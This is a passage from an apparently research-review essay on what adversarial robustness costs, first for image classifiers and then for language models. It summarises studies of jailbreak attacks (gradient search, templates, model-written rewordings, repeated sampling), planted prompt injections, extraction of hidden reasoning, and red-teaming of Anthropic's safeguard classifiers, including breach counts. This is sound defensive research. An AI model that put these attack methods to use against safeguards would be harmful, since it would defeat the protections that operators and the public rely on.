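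After the attack, a typical input from one class looks exactly like a rare clean input from the other class, one with a misleading sturdy clue. A classifier that gets those rare inputs right must therefore get the attacked ones wrong. A classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%. One that uses only the sturdy clue is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

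More data or compute can't remove the trade-off in that task. Photographs are different, since people recognise them both accurately and fairly robustly. On CIFAR-10, both kinds of accuracy have risen between Mądry and colleagues' network and the current record, clean accuracy from 87.3% to 93.7% and robust accuracy from 44% to 74%. Making today's networks robust still lowers their clean accuracy, but better training has already reduced the loss.

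Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary image collections are full of forgeable clues. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With labels $y$ of $+1$ and $-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted change:

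$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Ordinary training rewards a feature for being useful, whether or not it is robust, so networks learn both sorts.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They might take a photograph of a dog, compute a tiny change that made an ordinary network call it a cat, and label the altered picture "cat", though people still see a dog. After altering and relabelling the whole training set, they trained a new network on it from scratch. The new network did well on ordinary test photographs with correct labels, so the faint changes must have contained patterns that help to identify cats. In one version, all images of a class received the same wrong label, so a network that had learned the visible content would have got nearly every test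 photograph wrong.

They also built a training set with mostly robust features. For each training photograph, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network's internal features matched those of the photograph. A new network trained on these images without attacks gained some robustness.

These experiments suggest that robustness costs more because adversarial training rules out fragile patterns that ordinary training can use. The network has to reach the same answers from other patterns, which may take more data and capacity to learn. The idea also explains why attacks computed on one network often fool another, since both are likely to have learned the same fragile patterns. It doesn't predict how large the extra cost should be.

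Fragile features are also only part of the explanation, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiments and confirmed that networks learn from the seemingly mislabelled images. But ordinary training on the robust images gave only 2.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training on the original images. They found that the supposedly robust images still contained fragile features. Filtering the data this way is therefore no substitute for adversarial training.

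Crawford and colleagues also looked for attacks that exploit a flaw specific to one network. They trained four copies of each network from different random starting points. An attack that also changes the copies' answers has probably altered a feature that all of them use, while one that hardly affects the copies has exploited a flaw specific to its target. Many of the weakest successful attacks on an ordinary network relied on such flaws, but stronger ones mostly altered shared features.

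Attacks built to exploit quirks were easy to disrupt. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, the network gave about 86% of the attacked images their original labels again, whereas 95% of standard attacks still worked. Adversarial training protected well against quirks, and altering the features of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network took changes of about 32/255. Adversarial training thus seems to solve two problems, attacks that exploit quirks and attacks that alter features, and nobody has worked out how much of its cost goes to each.

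### Regions that fill the space of images

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, consider every image that a network would accept as a member of a class. They define the network's region for "cat" as all possible images, including meaningless ones, that the network calls a cat with more than 90% confidence. To sample the region, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network reaches that confidence. They then calculate how many directions the samples spread in, using the participation ratio:

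$$d_{\mathrm{PR}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along the $j$th principal direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction, and 3,072 if the samples vary equally in all 3,072 directions of a CIFAR-10 image.

The ratio was about 3,060 for an undefended CIFAR-10 network and about 10 for real photographs of a single class. Another method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. An undefended ImageNet network had a ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap exponential misalignment. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the network confidently accepts exponentially many images that a person would reject.

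A region that extends in almost every direction is close to every image. Imagine a flat region with $d$ dimensions, placed at random in a space with $D$ dimensions, where every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. If the region is large enough, only the $D-d$ directions it lacks separate it from a random point. Each of these adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance, because that is the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The total is

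$$\frac{D-d}{6}$$

plus an extra term if the region is too small to reach the point along its own directions. For a region with few dimensions, the squared distance in CIFAR-10's space is about 500. For one with all 3,072, Salvatore and colleagues put it at about 50. Yet an attacker who changes every pixel value by 8/255 covers a squared distance of only 3. The toy model explains why extra dimensions bring a region closer, but not why it comes within an attacker's reach.

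They then measured 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to about 74%. The more robust networks had regions with fewer dimensions, and random starting points lay farther from those regions. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, roughly 25 times that of photographs. "Deer" was one of the few classes with the fewest dimensions. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, its region had a ratio of 80, and samples that began as noise ended up looking like deer.

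This evidence is a correlation, and the sampling method itself produces part of it. A fragile network becomes confident after a very small change to the starting noise. The samples then remain almost pure noise, which varies about equally in every direction, so the measured dimension is close to the maximum. For such a network, finding that the region fills the space is nearly the same as finding that a small change is enough to enter the region.

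The confidence threshold may matter too. Robust networks typically assign only 60% to 70% confidence to test images they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often assign at least 95%. A fixed 90% threshold therefore selects a more extreme set of images for a robust network, which could shrink its region.

The link between dimension and robustness is also weak in some cases. One of the 18 networks is much more robust than the undefended network, with a robust accuracy of 43%, but its region for "frog" has a participation ratio of 3,016, almost as high as the undefended network's average. Salvatore and colleagues did not directly test whether shrinking the regions causes robustness, which would require training a network to shrink them without showing it any attacks, then measuring its robust accuracy.

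### Which results set a minimum price?

A lower bound holds for every method that meets its assumptions, including methods nobody has invented yet, while results measured on existing networks may not hold for networks trained with a new method.

| Result | What it establishes | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and colleagues, $\sqrt{d}$ more examples | Lower bound on data | Gaussian data |
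| Bubeck and Sellke, $\sqrt{nd/p}$ | Lower bound on the Lipschitz constant | Isoperimetric data with noisy labels, if the network memorises noise |
| Wu and colleagues, $\sqrt{n/p}$ and $n^{1/d}$ | Lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant | Any bounded data with noisy labels, if the network memorises noise |
| Bubeck and colleagues; Degwekar and colleagues | Lower bounds on computation, some of which rely on cryptographic assumptions | Constructed tasks |
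| Tsipras and colleagues | Lower bound on the accuracy given up | A toy task |
| Zhang and colleagues | Upper bound on error | One-layer linear attention |
| Ilyas and colleagues; Crawford and colleagues; Salvatore and colleagues | Measurements | Networks that current methods produce |

The lower bounds account for only a tiny fraction of the estimated $10^{30}$ FLOPs. Suppose that 50,000 photographs are just enough for ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, that robustness takes $\sqrt{d}$ times as many, and that the network needs $d$ parameters per image. With every unknown constant set to one, that comes to 2.8 million images and 8.5 billion parameters. At the $7822ND$ FLOPs that Bartoldson and colleagues measured, one pass through the images would take about $1.8\times10^{20}$ FLOPs, roughly an eighth of what the record run used. The real constants may be much larger, and meeting a lower bound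 doesn't guarantee success. Still, no theorem so far rules out training a robust image classifier with far less compute.

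## For language models, does scale favour the attacker or the defender?

Image classifiers get most of their robustness from adversarial training that lasts for most or all of the training run. The developer of a language model has already paid for pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text, and can add adversarial training afterwards for a tiny fraction of that cost. This shortcut worked poorly for CLIP, so it was not guaranteed to work for text. A larger model usually costs more to defend, but it also usually costs more to attack, because each step of an automated search runs the target model or a substitute for it. Scale therefore favours the defender only if the cost of attacking grows faster than the cost of defending.

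### Testing models of many sizes

The main evidence comes from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, in which Nikolaus Howe and colleagues attacked two families of open language models. The ten Pythia models range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They are weak by current standards, but their developers trained them all on the same data, about 300 billion tokens, so they differ little except in size. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models have 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and are much more capable.

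Six of the seven tasks have only two possible answers, so there is little doubt about whether an attack worked. The model decides whether an email is spam, whether a film review is positive, which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful, which is more harmless, whether two passwords match, or which of two words is longer. Even tiny models can do most of these tasks. For example, the smallest Pythia model classifies 98% of clean emails correctly, and the largest 99%. The two tasks about chatbot conversations are much harder, and no model reached 75% on them. In the seventh task, Qwen2.5 models replied to harmful requests, and GPT-4o judged whether they had complied. The attack success rate counts only inputs that the model handled correctly before the attack.

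The team used three automated attacks that each add a short string of tokens to the input. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the strongest, requires the model's weights. BEAST doesn't use gradients, and a simple baseline tries random tokens.

### Size without safety training

Before any adversarial training, larger models were harder to attack on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the gradient attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million, and on word length, size made no visible difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models did somewhat better on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam.

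The pattern was clearer when the models had to refuse harmful requests, where each larger Qwen2.5 model resisted attacks better than the one below it. Alibaba had already given these models safety training, and Howe and colleagues suspect that larger models learn more from each safety training example.

Other studies of model size also disagree. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) lists one in which models trained on human feedback became harder to break as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. Another found no link between size and robustness within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters. In a third, one kind of attack took less effort against larger models.

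Search systems that use language models to match queries with documents may show why the results are so uneven. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (Liu, de Rijke and colleagues, 2025) reports that robustness to attack followed only a noisy trend with scale in ordinary models, but a precise one after adversarial training. Ordinary training does not reward robustness, so how robust a model becomes may depend on details that have little to do with its size.

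### What a few rounds of adversarial training achieve

Howe and colleagues next trained their classifiers against the attacks. In each round, they ran the attack on 200 training examples against the current model and added the results to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and the clean data, and strengthened the attack for the next round. On several tasks, five rounds, with only 1,000 attacked examples in total, cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% at every model size.

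In one test on spam, an attack that used a millionth of a Pythia model's pretraining compute on each email succeeded half the time. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

Accuracy on clean inputs usually stayed the same or improved, whereas the record CIFAR-10 network loses nearly six points. This is likely because the added text is irrelevant to the correct answer, so a model can learn to ignore it without discarding anything useful. By contrast, an attack on an image alters the pixels the network needs to recognise the object.

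Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer attacked examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But each round took so much more compute on a larger model that larger models needed more compute overall. Larger models that started out more robust stayed more robust during training, but their advantage did not grow.

### Attacks that the training left out

Developers cannot know which attacks their models will face. Training against the gradient attack also protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack. Training against random tokens gave much less protection against the gradient attack. It lowered that attack's success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75%, and reduced it even less on larger ones.

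The position of the added text mattered more than the method used to find it. All the training attacks put their text at the end of the input. When the team moved it to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When they moved it to the front, no model resisted reliably, whatever its size. This test used only one training run per model because the attack takes a lot of compute, but the failure appeared across the range of sizes.

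This failure is serious because an attacker can easily move text. A developer could also train against attacks at the front, but would then have to anticipate other variations and pay to train against each. The low cost of those first five rounds covers resistance to only one kind of attack in one position.

### When both sides spend more

An attacker's success rate rises smoothly with compute, both before and after adversarial training. With $\rho$ for the success rate and $\kappa$ for the compute spent, the results roughly follow

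$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\log_{10}\kappa + b$$

The fraction $\rho/(1-\rho)$ is the odds of success, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds by $10^a$. If $a$ is 1 and the attack's success rate starts at 1%, ten times the compute raises it to about 9%, and a hundred times the compute raises it to about 50%. Larger models usually had a smaller $a$, so extra compute helped the attacker less.

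To see who gains when both sides spend more, Howe and colleagues took Pythia spam classifiers at successive stages of adversarial training and calculated how much compute an attacker needed for a 2% success rate. They plotted this against the compute spent on adversarial training, using logarithmic scales on both axes. For a model of a given size, the trend is roughly

$$A = c\,D^{\,s}$$

where $A$ is the attacker's compute for one email, $D$ is the defender's total compute for adversarial training, $c$ is a constant, and $s$ is the slope of the line on the plot. At a slope of 1, the attacker would have to double spending each time the defender did, just to keep the success rate at 2%. Every slope in the study was below 1.

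Suppose the slope is 0.7. When the defender doubles $D$, the attacker needs only $2^{0.7}$, or about 1.6, times as much compute to keep a 2% success rate. If the attacker also doubles its compute, its success rate rises. If the defender uses 1,000 times as much compute, the attacker needs only about 126 times as much. In this example, adversarial training still increases the compute an attack needs, but the defender's compute grows faster.

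The attacker also starts with an advantage in compute. *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024), a talk by one of the study's researchers on earlier results from the project, reported that defenders had to use orders of magnitude more compute than attackers and called the balance "still very offense dominated". But the defender's compute protects every email the classifier processes, while the attacker's covers only one. At a 2% success rate, an attacker has to use compute on about 50 emails, on average, to get one through.

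Howe's team nevertheless think defence could win in the long run, because a larger model takes more compute to attack for the same amount of adversarial training. If this continues, then at some model size, attacking a single email will take more compute than adversarially training the whole model.

That forecast extends a trend in small classifiers well beyond the sizes tested. The slopes were also worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. The plot covers only adversarial training and leaves out the cost of pretraining a larger model. A company can ignore that cost if it wants a larger model anyway, but not if it is enlarging its spam filter only to make it robust. Gleave adds that larger models are more valuable to exploit, so attackers have reason to spend more on attacking them.

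### A larger bill but a smaller share of the budget

Canale used the data that Howe and colleagues had released to measure how the cost of defence changes with size. Canale registered the method, code and decision rule before examining the outcomes, which guards against choosing an analysis to suit the result. The reanalysis covers eight Pythia sizes from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two training runs per size on spam. For each run, Canale worked out how much adversarial training compute it took to hold a 128-iteration gradient attack to a success rate of 10% or less. With $B$ for that compute and $N$ for the number of parameters, the best fit was

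$$B \propto N^{0.60}$$

with a 95% interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78.

A model ten times larger therefore needs about four times as much defence compute ($10^{0.60} \approx 4$). It also needs ten times as much pretraining compute, because every Pythia model trained on the same number of tokens, so defence compute falls by about 60% as a share of pretraining compute. Over the full range of sizes, that share fell from about 0.3% to 0.03%. The two studies are consistent. Larger models are less compute-efficient in absolute terms, as Howe's team found, but defending them takes a smaller share of the developer's compute budget.

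The exponent was below 1 on the other three tasks as well.

| Task | Exponent | 95% interval | Defence compute for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 4.0 times |
| Film reviews | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 2.2 times |
| Matching passwords | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 2.5 times |
| Word length | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 3.1 times |

Canale treats the result for word length as undetermined, because its interval becomes too wide after a correction for testing several tasks at once.

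These figures also help to explain why growth could favour the defender even though every slope on the 2% plot favours the attacker. Each step of the gradient attack takes compute roughly proportional to the model's size. The largest model in the reanalysis is about 340 times the size of the smallest, so the same 128-step attack takes about 340 times as much compute. Training the model to resist that attack takes only about 33 times as much. At a fixed model size, extra compute helps the attacker more, but moving from the smallest model to the largest improves the defender's position about tenfold, if pretraining compute is not counted.

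The evidence for this comes from one author's analysis of one set of experiments, so it does not independently confirm the original study. The largest model tested is also a small classifier by current standards. To use similar amounts of compute on each model, Howe's team changed the training recipe with size. They trained the smallest models for 60 rounds and the largest for five, and strengthened the attack more slowly for the small ones. This probably inflated the compute needed to defend small models and made the estimated exponent too low. The four smallest models did share a recipe, and they gave an exponent of 0.25, but the interval of −0.37 to 0.87 is too wide to be conclusive. Weak evidence also suggests that the exponent rises with model size (p = 0.06), which would shrink the advantage for models larger than these.

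The exponent also depends on the training method. When the training used random tokens, no model of any size reached the 10% target against the gradient attack. The attack's lowest success rates were between 15% and 35%.

### Costly attacks and cheap ones

Both studies concentrate on an attack that uses a lot of compute, but real attackers can choose ones that use less. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures attacks on chatbots by the compute they use instead of the number of attempts. It counts the operations needed to run the target model, compute any gradients, run any second model that helps the attacker, and judge the replies. From these counts, it calculates the average compute spent on each harmful request by the time half of the requests have succeeded.

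The study compared three sizes of Qwen2.5, all with safety training, using three attacks. One searches with gradients, one has another language model revise the request, and one uses fixed templates. The compute figures below are in trillions of operations per request, and the success rates are for up to ten steps.

| Model size (parameters) | Gradient attack: cost of 50% success | Success rate | Model-written revisions: cost of 50% success | Success rate | Templates: cost of 50% success | Success rate |
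|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20 | 99% | 16 | 99% | 8 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 174 | 81% | 34 | 97% | 13 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 400 | 73% | 39 | 97% | 23 | 94% |

The gradient attack cost 20 times as much on the largest model as on the smallest, while the template attack cost only 2.8 times as much. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that a model's size protects it well against costly attacks but poorly against cheap ones.

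The success rates support this conclusion better than the compute figures do. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each step of the gradient attack takes roughly 15 times as much compute. Most of the 20-fold rise therefore comes from the model's size rather than from greater resistance to each step. The 2.8-fold figure is hard to interpret because it includes the compute used to judge the replies. The judge has 8 billion parameters whatever the target's size, so it accounts for nearly all the compute in a template attack on the smallest model. An attacker who reads the replies would not need the judge. But ten attempts with templates succeeded on 94% of requests to the largest model, so size gave little protection against them.

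Even the entry in the table that needs the most compute, at 400 trillion operations, would take an H100 chip only about a second at the speed assumed for the CIFAR-10 forecast.

Attackers can also avoid the extra compute needed to search on a large model by searching on a small one. Ehghaghi's team ran the gradient search on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and tried the results on Qwen3-8B, a newer model 16 times the size. These attacks succeeded on 15% of requests, and the rate levelled off as compute increased. The method is weak, but the compute it needs for the search does not depend on the size of the target. Larger models gave the defender an advantage in Canale's data, but that advantage depends on attackers having to search on the target itself.

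Training made more difference than size in these experiments. Template attacks on Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, succeeded on 50% of requests after the first stage of fine-tuning, 67% after the second and 90% after the third. The later stages undid most of the protection from the first, with no change in the model's size. Extra safety training for Qwen3-4B cut the success rate of model-written revisions from 98% to 75%, but raised that of the gradient attack from 36% to 67%, possibly because the training had used only attacks written in ordinary language.

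All these models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and none of the attacks was adapted to a particular defence. Within those limits, larger models mainly deter the more demanding attacks, which an attacker has little reason to use while attacks that need fewer resources still work. Defenders can also put a safeguard classifier in front of the main model, but these experiments did not include one.

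### How success grows with repeated attempts

A 2% success rate sounds low, but an attacker who tries 35 randomly chosen emails has about an even chance of getting at least one past the filter. If each attempt at something succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the attacker fails only if all $k$ attempts fail, which has probability $(1-p)^k$. At 1% per attempt, the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and about a 95% chance within 300.

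The formula requires attempts that differ. If a model always gives the same reply to the same input, sending that input a hundred times is no better than sending it once. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes an experiment that came close to this, because all hundred recorded attempts used the same text and the model's settings removed almost all randomness. The paper recommends checking what share of the replies are distinct. In its main tests, the share was 97% to 100%.

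Measured success rates usually rise more slowly than the formula suggests, even when the attempts differ. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain why in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, which examines attacks with 159 harmful requests on models including Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini. The results for any single request followed the formula. But researchers normally report the average over all requests, which rises more slowly because some requests are much harder than others.

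The following made-up example has three requests of different difficulty. The last row shows the result if every request had the same average chance of success.

| Request | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Medium | 1% | 63% | 100% |
| Hard | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| Average of the three | 3.7% | 58% | 88% |
| Same chance for every request | 3.7% | 98% | 100% |

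The easy request soon gives way, and the hard one then holds down the average. With many requests of widely varying difficulty, new ones keep giving way as the attempts mount up, and the average often follows a power law:

$$-\log(\text{average success rate}) \approx a\,k^{-b}$$

When most requests have succeeded, the left side is close to the share still failing. That share shrinks in proportion to $k^{-b}$, so a smaller $b$ means slower progress for the attacker. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this law with exponent $b$ appears only if the density of requests with success chance $p$ is proportional to $p^{\,b-1}$ near $p = 0$, where requests are very hard.

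For one model in the data, Llama 3 8B, the attacker's failure rate fell faster than a power law, which favoured the attacker. Every request succeeded within the number of attempts allowed, so there was no group of extremely hard requests to slow the average decline.

### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Developers want to estimate the risk from many attempts by testing only a few. Measuring each request's success rate over 100 attempts and putting it into the formula underestimates that risk. If a request fails all 100 times, its estimated chance of success is zero, so the formula predicts that it will never succeed, even though its true chance may be one in 500.

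Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead assume that the chances vary across requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They estimate its shape from the small test and then extrapolate. If $F_n$ is the share of requests still failing after $n$ attempts, the predicted share after $N$ attempts is

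$$F_N = F_n\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ describes how common very hard requests are and plays the same role as $b$.

They tested three attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, with two automated judges. For one simple attack on GPT-4.1-mini, the obvious method used results from 100 attempts to predict a 77% success rate after 1,000. The new method predicted 89%, and the measured rate was 93%. Across all twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, the average error was 12 percentage points for the obvious method and 1.7 for the new one. Success rates after 1,000 attempts ranged from 72% to 100%, and the choice of judge alone could change the result by nearly ten percentage points.

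For the same simple attack, the measured share of requests still failing fell from 16.7% after 200 attempts to 7.4% after 1,000. This is a power-law exponent of about 0.5, so halving the remaining failures takes about four times as many attempts. Feng and colleagues report the number of attempts needed for a 95% success rate in three combinations, and it ranged from 223 to 484.

A test with a single attempt can also rank attacks wrongly. On GPT-4.1-mini, the simple attack started with a lower success rate than a more sophisticated one but had overtaken it by the 15th attempt. A developer who tested each attack once would have defended against the one that was less effective over repeated attempts.

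The power law may be only an approximation. Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the exponent rises with the number of attempts. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of a request's success chance follows a bell curve, which implies fewer extremely hard requests than a beta distribution does. The remaining failures therefore disappear faster as the attempts continue. With the constants that Biroli fitted for Qwen2.5-7B, the formula gives an exponent of about 0.5 at 100 attempts and about 1.5 at 10,000. Halving the remaining failures means multiplying the number of attempts by about four when starting from 100, but only by about 1.6 when starting from 10,000.

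Other researchers had reported that after enough attempts, failures stop following the power law and fall exponentially, which is much faster. Biroli suggests this may happen because test sets are finite. Any fixed list of requests has a hardest one, and once only that one is left, the average has to follow the formula for a single request.

Biroli tested the model on five open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and its predictions from up to 100 attempts remained accurate at 10,000. Most of these tests disturbed the language model's internal representation of the request, which outsiders cannot do to a deployed chatbot. A check with altered text gave similar results. If the same pattern holds for deployed models, a developer who measures an exponent over 100 attempts and assumes that it stays fixed will overestimate how many requests the chatbot still resists after 10,000.

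## Can robustness be bought more cheaply after training?

A developer who can't afford to train a robust model can pay for protection each time someone uses the model. The model can reason for longer before it answers, a second model can screen the conversation, or the system can classify many noisy copies of an input and choose the most common label. A developer can add these defences to a finished model and use them only where the risk justifies the expense.

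### Letting the model reason for longer

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and developers can control roughly how much it writes. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI varied this amount for two such models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They did no adversarial training for the tasks they tested and, with few exceptions, gave the models no special prompts to resist attacks.

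Most of their tasks had one clearly correct answer. In the arithmetic tests, the attacker could write anything in a marked part of the prompt that the model was told to ignore. The attacker won if the model answered 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. The team also varied the attacker's resources, such as the length of the inserted text or the number of attempts. More resources helped the attacker, but when they were held fixed, the success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Instructions planted on web pages also stopped working in most settings once the model reasoned for long enough.

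For harmful requests, longer reasoning made the models more resistant to a fixed collection of 35 known jailbreaks, but it made little difference against an attacking model that could reword a request up to 25 times. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts however long the target reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues blame ambiguous rules rather than weak reasoning, arguing that more time may help a model apply a clear rule more reliably but can't make a vague one clear. The attacker often removed the malicious purpose from a request, leaving a question that OpenAI's policy allowed the target to answer, while the benchmark still counted the answer as harmful.

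Forty human red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing how much reasoning the model was using.

| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of attacks found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

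Going from the lowest level to the highest doubled the attackers' work but came nowhere near stopping them. Each level had only 20 successful attacks, so the small differences between the middle levels mean little.

Longer reasoning also improved accuracy on images with pixel changes of up to 16/255. However, the attack targeted Google's Bard, not the OpenAI model that classified the images. Transferred attacks like this are weaker, so the result doesn't show that reasoning would help against PGD computed on the OpenAI model itself.

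### When longer reasoning backfires

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on 12 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Each model was given a reasoning budget of between 100 and 16,000 tokens, cut off at the limit, and prompted to continue if it stopped early. With the largest budget, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of instructions planted in its data, up from 35% with the smallest. It kept a secret in its prompt about 80% of the time, up from 60%. Larger budgets again brought no clear gain on harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused around 70% of them at every budget.

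Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating 16,000 tokens with QwQ-32B takes about $10^{15}$ operations. At the chip speed and rental price used for the CIFAR-10 forecast, this would take about 2.4 seconds and cost about a fifth of a cent. The true cost is higher because real text generation is less efficient. It is still small for one answer, but it is 160 times the cost of the smallest token budget. Even with 16,000 tokens, the model followed a quarter of the planted instructions.

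These gains also depend on the attacker seeing only the final answer. When Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning itself, longer reasoning budgets made the results worse. R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning was free of the planted instructions about 90% of the time at 100 tokens, but less than 20% of the time at 16,000. Each extra token gives the model another chance to write something damaging. How much harm this does depends on the attacker's goal, since a planted instruction that appears only in the reasoning may have no effect, but a leaked password is useful to any attacker who can read it there.

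Hiding the reasoning removes only part of this risk. In a public competition, attackers extracted hidden reasoning from both o1 models at least ten times within 8,000 attempts. Models that use tools can also act before they finish reasoning. In a simulation of this kind of tool use, Phi-4-reasoning avoided an unsafe action in 100% of cases with a budget of 100 tokens, but in only about 87% with a budget of 8,000.

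*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that the gains vary so much because reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. Models that are already fairly robust would therefore gain the most. In its experiments, extra reasoning added more robustness when the base model was more robust, and differences in model size did not explain the pattern. If this is right, longer reasoning can't replace adversarial training, but a small amount of training on attacked data would make longer reasoning more worthwhile.

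### Screening the conversation with a second model

A safeguard classifier only has to recognise forbidden subjects, not answer the user's question, so it can be much smaller than the model it protects. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described the best-known version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They generated synthetic training examples from a written "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. They varied these examples automatically and added large pools of harmless text to limit false alarms. One classifier then checked the user's input, and another checked the output as the main model wrote it.

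Red-teamers spent thousands of hours attacking an early prototype. Its developers then built a refined version, which refused far fewer queries and cost less to run, and tested it with automated attacks. It still added 23% to the computing cost and refused 0.38% of real queries. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), by an Anthropic team that included Sharma, reports that the computing cost and refusals limited the refined version's use. The paper also describes attacks that exploited the fact that neither of the two classifiers saw the whole exchange.

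The first change was to use a single classifier that reads the output together with the input. This made the system harder to fool but increased the cost of screening by half. Screening in two stages then reduced the cost. A small classifier read every exchange and passed suspicious ones to a larger, better classifier. The small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the total was about $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ of the cost of running the large classifier on everything.

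In the final version, a linear probe replaces the small classifier. As the main model processes each token, it produces internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies them by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score. For a model the size of Google's Gemma 3 27B, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe passes 5.5% of traffic to the large classifier, so the system uses about 5.5% of the compute needed to run that classifier on everything, roughly an eighth of what the previous version used.

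Training the probe is harder than running it. Each training conversation has a single label, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to judge every token as it appears. Cunningham and colleagues average the raw score $z$ over the last $M = 16$ tokens and give each position $t$ a weight in the training loss:

$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k},\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}$$

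Suppose two conversations start with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful. Training without the weights would push the probe's score for the shared paragraph towards fifty-fifty. The weights make low-scoring tokens count very little, so the probe can treat the paragraph as harmless. In a conversation that stays harmless, a high-scoring token gets a large weight, so training strongly discourages false alarms.

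### What the red-teamers found

Red-teamers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a breach as high-risk if a single method drew answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Compute, relative to the 2025 design | Attempts | High-risk breaches | Real queries refused |
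|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 28% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

In about 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, attackers found one high-risk breach, which took 30 hours to find. No method got the system to answer all eight questions. The final system adds about 0.8% to computation, assuming the rebuilt 2025 design added about 23%, as the original did.

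This saving is better established than the gain in robustness. At the rebuilt system's breach rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about four breaches on average, but they would produce one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The team also changed the questions and rewards between some rounds, which makes breach rates harder to compare. The rebuilt 2025 design already refused only 0.073% of real queries, so most of the fall in false refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% didn't come from the new design.

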